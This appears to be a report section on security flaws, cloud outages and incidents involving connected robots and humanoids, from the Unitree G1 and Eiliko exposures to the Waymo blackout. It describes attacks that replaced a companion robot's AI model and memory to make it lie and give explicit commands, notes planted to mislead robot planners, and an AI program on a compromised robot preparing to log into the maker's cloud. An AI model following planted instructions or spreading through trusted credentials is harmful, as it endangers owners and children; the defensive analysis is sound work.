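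The number of altered recordings affects how well inspection works. If someone checked a random 1% of the collection and recognised every altered recording, they would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one if there were 230, but only a 3% chance if there were three. A company that also records who supplied each item can remove everything from a suspect contributor and retrain from an earlier, clean model. This costs more than further training on clean data, but avoids building on a poisoned model.

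## Security examinations of robots on sale

Researchers have demonstrated poisoned robot models mainly in their own laboratories, but they have found more ordinary security flaws in robots that anyone can buy, including several humanoids. These flaws include shared keys and servers that don't check who is giving a command.

### How researchers examine a robot

Researchers usually begin by buying the robot. Mayoral-Vilches combined the common methods to examine the G1. Opening the robot's chest shows which computers and connectors it has. Copying its files can reveal stored keys, which are secret numbers used to encrypt data or prove identity. Recording its network traffic shows where it sends data and how often. Researchers then test suspected flaws on robots they own or have permission to use, and normally inform the maker before publishing.

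Testing one robot can be enough to prove that a flaw exists, because other robots with the same software version normally have it too. Measuring how often a robot falls, by comparison, takes many trials. A security test doesn't show whether anyone has used the flaw to cause harm. But a lack of reported attacks doesn't prove there were none, since an owner may never notice that a stranger watched through the robot's camera.

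Attackers sometimes exploit such flaws. PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots* reports that in 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums, spied on the owners, shouted slurs at them and harassed their dogs. A vacuum can do little physical damage, but a humanoid robot could injure someone with its arms or by falling on them.

### The G1's unannounced reports and shared keys

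Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 sends a report to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. The robot connected to the servers within five seconds of starting up and restored a broken connection within seconds. The team read the traffic for ten minutes, long enough for two or three reports. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and listed the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and the running programs.

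It is less clear whether the G1 also sends sound, pictures or maps of its surroundings. The summary of Mayoral-Vilches's longer report says the robot transmits audio and visual data, but in the shorter paper he and his colleagues say their limited inspection could not confirm this. They did find that the robot records sound and video continuously and has software for streaming video to a cloud service.

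The team recorded the robot sending about 1.03 megabits a second to one server, more than 8,000 times the rate needed to send a 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes. The figure may describe a short burst, or the robot may have sent a lot of data that the team did not read. Recording the traffic over several days and decrypting it could show which explanation is correct.

Telemetry can make a robot safer. A maker who sees knee motors overheating in many robots can warn owners before a robot collapses. However, the G1's operator received no notice of the telemetry and so could not weigh that benefit against the loss of privacy.

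Blocking a robot's connection can also lead the manufacturer to disable it. Qubit's *Egy férfi addig bütykölte a robotporszívóját* (2026) describes an iLife A11 robot vacuum that the company disabled remotely after its owner blocked its constant telemetry in 2025. The owner, an engineer, eventually got it to work without the cloud, which few owners of a humanoid robot could do.

The shared keys are a more direct safety problem. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found the same key for configuration files in several G1s, and another for wireless set-up in all G1, H1 and R1 humanoids. Anyone who extracts such a key from one robot can use it on the others. Anyone within Bluetooth range could combine the wireless key with a flaw in the set-up software to take full control of the robot's computer.

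The wireless flaw also affects Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Makris and Finisterre, who discovered the flaw, warned that an infected robot could search for others nearby and take them over without human help.

Despite these flaws, the team considers the G1's security the most mature it has seen in a commercial robot. That judgement is hard to rely on because, in the comparison behind it, the team credits the robot with having no built-in secrets, which contradicts the discovery of shared keys. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, which sells the AI security software that the paper recommends as a defence. This commercial interest matters less for the finding about shared keys than for the recommendation, because other researchers can check the keys on their own robots.

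### UniBLEed and the unchecked firmware

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, an examination of the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the G1. Unitree's cloud service held a key for each robot's wireless set-up. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the service checked that a person had a valid account but not that the account owned the robot. Anyone with an account could therefore get the key to someone else's robot.

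With that key, an attacker within Bluetooth range could use further flaws in the robot's software to gain root control, meaning unrestricted control of its computer. A separate flaw allowed an attacker to gain the same control through a local network. Giving each robot its own key is better than using the same key for all of them, but the missing check in the cloud removed much of the benefit.

Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots whose firmware, the software installed on a device, ranged from version 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in a public register of flaws, rates the wireless flaw as high in severity and lists all firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected, a wider range than Laflamme tested.

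He also had one infected G1 take over another, but he tested only two robots, in the same room. The test shows that the attack can spread but doesn't measure how far. Suppose that a G1's Bluetooth signal reaches ten neighbouring homes and that one home in 100 has another G1. An infected robot would then reach 0.1 others on average, so the spread would soon die out. In a warehouse where 50 G1s work within range of each other, one infected robot could eventually lead to the takeover of the other 49. Robots that travel between sites could carry the infection further.

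Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and this stopped the version of the attack he had demonstrated. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key copied before the fix. Only a change on the robots themselves could make those keys useless or remove the flaws that follow.

It is uncertain whether Unitree has made that change. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not verify any firmware version that fixed the flaws. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked this himself. Owners should install it, but safety assessments should not yet count the flaw as repaired.

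Unitree's response to researchers seems to have improved. The company stopped replying to the 2025 team after an initial exchange, according to Piacente's *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (2026). Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in rewards for his reports.

### What a hijacked android can do

Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a staged demonstration in which security researchers took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed towards the reporter on a researcher's command, swinging its fist. The demonstration shows that an attacker who controls a robot's software can create a risk of it hitting someone, though it doesn't show how hard the robot could have hit.

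Root control also weakens the case for keeping safety functions onboard. These functions still work when the network fails, but an attacker who controls the onboard computer may be able to switch them off. If the same computer detects people, limits speed and keeps the robot balanced, one intrusion can disable all three safeguards in a deliberate common-cause failure.

A safeguard outside the robot may not help either. In the Siemens factory cell that Ding and colleagues built, the stop command comes from outside the G1, but the robot's own software has to carry it out. An attacker could change that software. Cutting the power stops the robot whatever its software does, but the robot then falls. A better design would put limits on force and speed in separate motor controllers that nobody can reprogram over the network.

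An attacker can also misuse a robot's safeguards, such as its emergency stop. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in the controller app of the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch through its cameras or trigger its emergency stop without a login. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network lock out the operator. When INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published its warning, it knew of no fix. On a humanoid robot, an emergency stop could cause a fall while the robot is helping someone down the stairs.

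### When the flaw is in the cloud

Energize Lab's Eiliko is a pocket-sized companion robot that holds spoken conversations. It sends what it hears to the company's servers, where an AI model writes its replies. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) relays an investigation by the technology magazine The Verge, which found that the engineer Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from 68,000 robots, apparently the company's whole active fleet. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children.

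Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* gives 8.3 million conversations instead. Both figures come from Azdoufal's research. It is unclear why they differ, but the difference doesn't affect the safety finding.

Azdoufal could change the robots' behaviour as well as read their data. In a test that a reporter had agreed to, he altered one robot's memory so that it falsely told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident. He could also replace the AI model, the voice and the instructions that governed the robot's personality. Some protections still worked, and the robot warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes to the whole fleet at once, but he demonstrated them only on individual robots.

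A toy like this can frighten or mislead a child but can hardly injure anyone by moving. An android whose planner runs in the cloud could also injure people through its movements. If its servers had the same flaw, a stranger could replace the planner and choose which objects the robot picked up and who received them. Onboard force limits would still work, but they would not prevent a semantic hazard such as handing a child the wrong medicine.

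Azdoufal had found a similar flaw in February 2026, when he wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to analyse how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The digital pass for his own vacuum also worked for all the others. PC Gamer reports that he could control more than 7,000 robots, while Qubit gives 6,700. He could watch and listen through them and see floor plans of their owners' homes.

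DJI attributed the flaw to its servers' failure to check permissions properly. Shark's vacuums had a related problem. Each one carried a digital certificate that proved its identity, but the certificate's permissions were so broad that one vacuum could send commands to others. A researcher known as tokay0 tested this on two vacuums he had bought. He used the first to control the second remotely and, on models with the necessary hardware, to access the live camera, stored map and Wi-Fi password.

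In both cases, and in Unitree's cloud service, the server recognised a genuine account or device but did not check which robots it was allowed to control, so one customer could control other customers' robots.

| Product | Where the flaw was | Robots exposed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU | Cloud service and robot | Any G1 EDU within Bluetooth range | Cloud check added in July 2026; firmware fix unverified |
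| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Controller app | Any whose internal Wi-Fi the attacker can join | None known when INCIBE published its warning |
| DJI Romo | Cloud service | About 7,000 | Main flaw repaired within days; others remained at first |
| Shark vacuums | Cloud service | Number unknown | Cloud repair on 20 July 2026 |
| Energize Lab Eiliko | Cloud service | About 68,000 | No response from the maker |

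The number of exposed Shark vacuums is uncertain because the researcher did not try to control strangers' machines. In 24 hours, he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one cloud region. About 674,000 of these vacuums sent a type of reply linked to the command feature. It is plausible that a very large number were exposed, but this doesn't prove that he could have controlled them all.

### Why cloud flaws spread further and close faster

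An attacker who needs to be within Bluetooth range has to reach robots one at a time, unless an infection spreads between them. At ten minutes per robot, including travel, attacking 10,000 robots would take almost 70 days without a break. An attacker who exploits a flawed cloud service can use a program to send the same command to all of them within minutes, from anywhere.

A hijacked server can be more dangerous than a failed one. If each android has a person within reach 1% of the time, a random outage that stops 10,000 androids would stop about 100 of them within reach of someone. An attacker who can see through their cameras could wait until each android was close to a person, and could choose a harmful movement instead of a stop.

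The maker's central server also makes repairs fast. Once the maker corrects the permission check there, every robot benefits, including those whose owners never install updates. SharkNinja repaired its flaw this way, and Qubit reports that owners of DJI vacuums didn't have to do anything either. A flaw in the robot's own software remains on each robot until that robot is updated. If 70% of 10,000 owners installed the update in the first month, 3,000 robots would still have the flaw.

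A central fix can leave other flaws in place. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that after DJI fixed the main flaw, people could still view video from a vacuum without its security PIN. Money.bg's *Как един потребител без да иска се превърна в "Големия брат* reports that DJI at first declared the problem solved while Azdoufal, who found it, was demonstrating it to journalists. A new test by the person who found a flaw is therefore better evidence that it has been fixed than the maker's announcement.

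The repair also requires the maker to act. The Verge spent more than a month trying to reach Energize Lab and got no answer from the ten company email addresses it wrote to, according to a Russian news report, *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026). Owners cannot repair the company's servers, and if they disconnect the robot, it can no longer hold a conversation. The owner of an android with a cloud planner would face the same choice between an unsafe connection and a much less useful robot.

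Cybernews also reports that hackers had already compromised one of Energize Lab's servers. This doesn't show that they controlled any robots, but it makes it less likely that only a researcher would have found the flaw.

### What the scores and the flaw database measure

Examining one humanoid robot can't show whether it is more secure than another. Surve and colleagues tried to compare humanoid platforms by scoring their defences against known kinds of attack, and the scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. A score of 79.5% does not mean that the robot would withstand 79.5% of attacks, and one serious flaw in a cloud service could outweigh many good defences. The scores are more useful for finding missing protections than for predicting how often someone will take over a robot.

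A flaw database published on 2 December 2026 covers many more products. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, collected publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., 255 of the records concern robots specifically:

- In 167 of them, or 65.5%, an attacker could use the flaw over a network without a login or any action by the user.
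- The group could confirm a repair for 127, or 49.8%. Among flaws in AI software, the share was 90%.
- By the group's own assessment, which is not a count of attacks, 81 of the flaws, or 31.8%, could seriously endanger people.

These are percentages of recorded flaws, so they don't show that 65.5% of robots are open to attack over a network. One badly designed robot can account for many records, and robots that nobody has examined don't appear in the database at all.

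The low number of confirmed fixes may understate how many flaws have been repaired, because a fix may exist without confirmation. For example, the researcher has not checked the repair reported in Unitree's version 1.5.5.0. Even if half of the 128 recorded flaws without a confirmed fix had been repaired, 64 would remain, a quarter of the total.

The most useful figure for physical safety would be how many of the 81 serious flaws remain unfixed. If they were fixed as often as the others, about 41 would lack a confirmed fix. The real number could be lower if makers fix serious flaws first, or higher if those flaws are harder to fix.

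Researchers' choice of targets affects all of these figures. They often examine products they can afford and take home. The G1 has received far more public attention than Apollo 2, which works in customers' factories, where an outsider cannot easily take one apart. The shortage of published flaws in Apollo 2 is therefore no evidence that it is more secure. Researchers also choose which parts to test. Only eight of the 1,134 records the group assessed across robots, drones and AI software described flaws that someone would have to touch the hardware to exploit, but this may partly be because fewer people look for such flaws.

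Better tools for finding flaws could increase the number published even if robots do not become less secure. Azdoufal used an AI tool to examine his vacuum, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known past bugs in a test without hints. Makers can use the same tools before they sell a robot, so the effect on safety depends on who finds the flaws first and how quickly makers fix them.

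Many of the people who publish these findings also earn money from security. VicOne, which helped build the database, sells security services to robot makers and operators, according to The Robot Report. CTFtime's event listing names researchers from VicOne's laboratory as organisers of the hacking community's village, an exhibition and testing area. A company in this business benefits when customers think robots are vulnerable, so VicOne's judgement that 81 flaws are physically serious deserves some caution. The descriptions of individual flaws are easier to verify.

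Rewards encourage researchers to look for dramatic flaws, but a maker that pays has usually accepted that the flaw is real. DJI reportedly paid Azdoufal $30,000, though it did not make clear which discovery the payment was for.

### From the robot to other devices, and back

A robot often shares a network with the other connected devices in a building. An intruder who obtains a home's Wi-Fi password from a Shark vacuum could join the network from near the house and look for vulnerable computers or cameras. The G1 creates a similar risk because it sends sound, video and laser scans over its local network without encryption. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that anyone listening on the same part of the network could collect this data.

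The team also tested whether an attacker could use the G1 as a base for further attacks. They installed an AI program on the robot and had it map the connections to Unitree's cloud. The cloud rejected anonymous logins. The program then prepared to log in with the robot's own credentials, but the researchers did not let it continue. The experiment shows that a compromised robot gives an attacker a trusted position, but it does not show that an attack on Unitree's cloud would have succeeded.

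An android could extend such an attack into the physical world. If it has permission to unlock the front door, anyone who controls it could unlock the door too. Even if the lock is not connected, the android might open the door by hand, or press a button on a machine that its owner had deliberately kept off the network.

An intruder can also move in the opposite direction, from a compromised old camera or router to an android on the same network. Laflamme's network flaw gave root control of the G1 EDU from such a position, without the need to be within Bluetooth range, so the android could be no better protected than the weakest device able to reach it.

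Products can also be connected through their maker's servers. Money.bg reports that DJI's portable power stations used the same servers as its vacuums, which brought the number of devices Azdoufal could reach to more than 10,000. If a household's humanoid robot and power station shared a maker's servers in this way, one faulty permission check could expose both, even if they were on separate home networks.

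The common advice is to isolate robots. Piacente reports that some police departments already use the G1 and that security specialists recommend keeping such robots away from critical networks, limiting their permissions and requiring digitally signed firmware. Modern Robotics & A.I. advises households to put connected devices on a separate Wi-Fi network. This works for a vacuum, which can clean a floor without access to the door lock, but an android that has to open doors needs some way to communicate with the lock.

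A building could allow only the commands the android needs. For example, the lock might let the android close the door at any time but require the owner to confirm on a phone before it opens the door. This rule also helps against instructions planted in web pages or signs, provided it runs on the lock or a separate controller. If it ran on the android, an attacker with root control could remove it.

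## Field records of outages, ended services and injuries

Connected machines can also fail without an attacker, when a data centre breaks down, the mains power goes out or the maker runs out of money. The best evidence comes from home devices and driverless taxis, which have stopped working in large numbers and in front of witnesses. Reports about humanoids mainly describe kicks and falls, and most don't give a network fault as the cause.

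### Home devices in the Amazon outage

On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage lasting several hours. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reports that Amazon traced the outage to its domain name system, which converts web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage* says that, according to some reports, the outage disrupted 1,000 or more apps and services. Users of Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers said their devices had stopped working. This Week in Security's *Amazon's cloud outage takes much of the internet down with it* (2025) also mentions Roomba robot vacuums that could not connect.

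Of the devices affected by the AWS outage, Eight Sleep's beds had the fault most relevant to robots. The beds heat and cool the sleeper and have buttons for changing the temperature without a phone, but *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* reports that the buttons work only with an internet connection. One user woke up too hot and kept tapping them with no effect. Another user's bed stayed nine degrees above room temperature, according to MacTrast (2025), and Eight Sleep had no offline mode at the time. Its chief executive apologised to "some of our users", promised a fix and said the company was restoring features as AWS recovered.

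A humanoid robot could have the same flaw if its stop button or spoken "stop" command has to reach a server before the motors respond. Those controls would not work without a connection. A buyer can check for this by disconnecting the robot from the network and trying every control.

### Driverless taxis in a San Francisco blackout

Two months later, on 20 December, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and can usually cross by itself. When its software is uncertain, the car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that crossing is safe, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so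 many cars sent requests at once that some replies came late.

In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, an average of almost twice per car. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary traffic jams. The trouble began at about 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed, and Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

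Waymo robotaxis stood at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Stanford CIS noted that some were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

The stalled cars obstructed emergency crews and public transport, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

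Suspending Waymo's service stopped new trips but didn't clear the cars already in the road. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. At 8:24 p.m., Waymo's chief executive told the mayor that all cars had pulled over or were heading back to base, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo resumed service in most areas the next day.

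### A backlog or a broken network

Accounts differ on whether the cars lost their connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that the 5G mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing cites only the backlog of requests as the cause. But two days after the blackout, a company spokesperson said that the blackout's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to a San Francisco Standard article reposted by LightSource.

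The backlog was probably the main cause. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold, which a weak mobile signal at the cars can't explain. Waymo could also direct the fleet to park, so many cars must still have had a connection. Areas without a signal may have made the delays worse. In either case, the cars' fallback was to wait where they were. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service.

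Waymo has since changed the procedure so that, in a regional blackout, it can tell its cars to cross dark signals without human confirmation (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This prevents the surge of requests, but it also removes the human check when intersections are most chaotic. The change helps only with dark signals. Waymo cars stalled again during the city's celebrations on 4 July 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*).

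An android that needs remote approval before it hands over anything dangerous would work much like these cars. A blackout could cause thousands of androids to request approval at the same moment, for instance because kitchens are dark and their cameras can't read labels. This could happen even if the operator's own systems were all working.

### The fleet stoppage in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had a similar stoppage on 31 March 2026. At least 100 of its cars halted in traffic in Wuhan, according to a Reuters report cited by Singh in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so roughly a tenth of the fleet there stopped.

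Police spoke only of a "system failure". A column on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with their cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" procedure that made each car stop where it was. That explanation fits the way they stopped, but it is the column's own account.

If it is correct, the cars entered a supposedly safe state in the lanes of busy ring roads, as their designers intended. According to the column, there were several rear-end collisions, and one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. The car's emergency button and screen phone brought no effective help, and traffic police eventually freed the passenger. Singh notes that the doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu.

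Recovery also took much longer than in San Francisco. Baidu suspended the service the next day and had not resumed it by 9 July, when most of the cars were under covers in remote car parks.

Whether an android can safely stop in place also depends on where it is. It could block the way out if it froze in a narrow hallway during a fire, though in the middle of a living room it would only be a nuisance. It needs enough onboard perception and planning to choose a better spot and get there after the connection fails. The Wuhan cars apparently either lacked that ability or had instructions not to use it.

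### Moxie and the end of a service

A cloud service can also close permanently. Moxie was a $799 robot that held conversations with children, including autistic children whose parents used it to support their social development. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), its American maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing and expected all Moxies to stop working, probably within days. A funding round had fallen through, according to Latin Times, and only people who had bought their robot in the previous 30 days could get a refund.

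Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* explains that Moxie's conversation depended on a large language model in the cloud, which Embodied paid for. The robots themselves had not broken. Some parents filmed their children saying goodbye to them.

Embodied then offered owners a way to keep using the robot. According to AppleInsider, it planned to release OpenMoxie, a program that runs on a home computer and replaces the company's server. Owners first had to install a final over-the-air update. The company's notice to owners, published by Robots-Blog as *OpenMoxie Release*, says the cloud service would end by 30 January, about seven weeks after the announcement. It also says that customer support was no longer available and directs people with questions to an online forum. An owner who missed the messages, or whose robot was in a cupboard, could easily have missed the deadline.

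Owners of Neato robot vacuums lost less than Moxie owners when the vacuums' maker closed its servers, because a vacuum's main job runs onboard, while Moxie's ran in the cloud. Fight to Repair's *A Cloudy Future* reports that the vacuums still clean when started by hand, but that scheduling, the app and separate cleaning zones no longer work.

A similar closure would leave some androids able to walk but not to plan, and they would stop receiving security updates. A replacement server written by volunteers could keep the robots useful, but it might send movement commands that nobody had tested on that model. This risk, which was minor for a small talking robot, would be much greater for an android that can lift a pan.

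### Losing a model while the maker survives

A robot can also lose its AI model while its maker is still in business. Companies that sell access to models over the internet retire old versions, and they can suspend a version or a customer's account. If the robot's maker has no replacement ready, the outage has no end date.

If the maker switches to a newer model, the robot keeps working but may suddenly behave differently. In the fruit-basket experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, some models followed the misleading notes far more often than others. Replacing an android's planner could therefore make it several times more or less likely to obey a planted note, even if nothing on the robot changed. The maker should test such a switch like any other update, which takes time. The seven weeks that Moxie's owners had might be enough to connect a new planner, but perhaps not to repeat the safety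 tests.

### Humanoids filmed out of control

Of five humanoid incidents reported between June and September 2026, only one was reportedly caused by a lost connection. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, a humanoid lay on the floor and thrashed its arms and legs while staff tried to stop it. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) says it had reportedly lost contact with its remote controller. The account relies on a social media video, which doesn't show whether the robot lost the connection before or after it fell.

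Even if the report is right, the robot lost its link to a remote controller, not necessarily to a cloud service. Its fallback would still have failed, since losing a controller should lead to a safe stop. Cutting the power would have been reasonable once the robot was on the floor, because it could not fall any further. The staff's struggle suggests that they had no quick way to cut it.

In Shaoxing on 7 September, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español (*Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba*, 2026). The developers blamed faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Either fault could occur in a robot with no internet connection.

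Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes a humanoid in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. After a customer pushed it, the robot moved towards him and made several kicking movements. The newspaper lists the robot's programming, contact sensors and a remote operator as possible explanations. If a remote operator was responsible, a working connection contributed to the incident by letting that person direct the kicks.

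In a fourth incident, a robot kicked a child. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, it kicked without checking whether anyone was within reach. A faster network would not have helped, but a barrier or an onboard proximity sensor could have prevented the contact.

The remaining case involved only the robot. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a humanoid in China that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out sparks. The network had no reported role.

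These reports are good evidence that humanoids can hit people, but they don't reliably explain why, since most of the explanations come from developers or from people who watched a short video. The robots' logs could establish what caused the Beijing and Saratov incidents if they record the commands received and the state of the connection.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). He says that Figure dismissed him in September, days after his most direct safety complaints (Newsio).

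Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that the fired worker accuses the company of rejecting several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* reports that he also alleges that a malfunctioning robot left a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to prospective investors. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

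These are claims in a lawsuit, not findings of a court. Even if the refrigerator story is true, the gash doesn't show how hard the robot would hit a person, because that depends on its speed, the part that makes contact and whether the person can move away.

The alleged danger comes from the strength of the robot's limbs, not its connectivity. Running the AI model onboard protects a Figure robot from a cloud outage but doesn't reduce the force its arms can exert.

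If a robot malfunctions inside a company and damages a refrigerator but injures nobody, outsiders may hear of it only if an employee sues, so the public record may omit similar incidents.

### What the incident records leave out

Even an event with thousands of witnesses can produce an incomplete record. The San Francisco blackout led to several different counts:

| Source | Event | Count |
|---|---|---|
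| Waymo | Stops of two minutes or more in the blackout area | 1,593 |
| SFMTA | Separate incidents that the public or city staff reported | 42 |
| SFCTA | Cars that people had to retrieve | At least 63 |
| Waymo | Cars that first responders moved | 2 |
| SFMTA | Incidents in which first responders moved cars | At least 4 |

The city learned of only one incident for every 38 stops. Most of the unreported stops were probably harmless, but SFMTA also says that its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Later accounts can also introduce errors. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure, which came from Waymo, counts stops, and only 829 cars were in the area.

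Waymo could give that figure because California's utilities commission requires driverless taxi companies to report every stop of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help. The company at first claimed the data were confidential, then released the total for this one event. It declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic. Operators of humanoid robots have no comparable duty to report stalls, falls and near misses. General rules on workplace or product accidents may cover a serious injury, but not a fall that injures no one.

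Accident databases also lack a category for network causes. The AI Incident Database lists the Wuhan stoppage as a "reported system failure", so someone searching for lost connections could miss it. A more useful record would include whether the connection was working, which computer sent the last command and what fallback the robot used. Public videos can't fill this gap, because people share clips of robots thrashing but rarely of robots standing still after losing their server.

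Nobody can calculate a rate from the recorded humanoid injuries, because the filmed incidents come with no figure for hours of operation. For driverless taxis, at least the distance is published; Singh reports that Apollo Go cars have covered more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver on board.

Suppose that 100 androids each work 2,000 hours and injure nobody. By the statistical rule of three, zero injuries in 200,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5 per 100,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 androids in constant use would injure about 1,300 people a year. If only one injury in five became public, zero reported injuries among the first 100 androids would be compatible with up to about 6,600 injuries a year in the larger fleet.

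Many humanoids work behind barriers or beside a trained handler, so their records include little time within reach of ordinary people. If someone is within reach of a humanoid for 1% of its working time in a factory and 10% in a home, the same robot could injure people ten times as often per hour at home. The rate might be higher still around children and frail people, who are less able to get out of the way.

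## Studies of human supervision of connected robots

A trained handler can pull a humanoid robot away from a child, but few households could afford to hire one. A connection lets someone elsewhere do part of that job by watching through the robot's cameras, correcting its mistakes and stopping it. Remote supervision can help even with robots designed to need very little human help. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a group of such robots working underground. At the first field event, the one human supervisor noticed that they sometimes reported the wrong objects or places.

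The connection also makes supervision harder. Video reaches the supervisor late, and the same person may be responsible for dozens of robots. A bad decision may come from a computer owned by a company the supervisor has never dealt with.

### Who decides what the android does

At least five parties influence what happens when an android brings biscuits to a child with a nut allergy:

- The robot maker chooses the sensors, writes the movement software and sets the limits on force and speed.
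- The model provider trains the planner and can replace it with a new version.
- The cloud host runs the servers and decides which requests wait when they are busy.
- The data source, here the website with the ingredient list, supplies the facts.
- The owner gives the order and decides which rooms, locks and accounts the android can use.

If the ingredient list is out of date, the child could get hazelnut biscuits without anyone noticing the mistake. A remote operator would see the packet but might not see the page that the planner relied on.

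The party that sees a danger often can't correct its cause. An owner who sees a robot acting dangerously in the kitchen can't inspect its AI model, and the provider that could withdraw a faulty model can't see the kitchen. A remote stop command may also depend on someone else's equipment. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) describes robot dogs whose video and commands travel through the manufacturer's servers. If those servers fail, the operator loses video and control at the same time. However the law assigns liability, the companies need to agree before the robot goes on sale who may pause the fleet and who may restart it.

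### How delay degrades remote control

In teleoperation, the operator moves, the robot follows, the camera sends back a picture, and the operator corrects the movement. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, gives the delay around this loop as a sum:

T(total) = T(command) + T(processing) + T(slowest part) + T(video)

The third term is the response time of the slowest body part that the task needs. Suppose the command takes 50 ms to arrive, processing takes 20 ms, the gripper takes 150 ms to respond and the video takes 100 ms to return. The operator then sees the result after 320 ms. A network that halved the command and video delays would still leave 245 ms. The team also found smoothing filters that took less than 0.01 ms to compute but delayed some movements by more than 200 ms. A company therefore has to measure the delay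 in the robot's physical movements as well as in its software.

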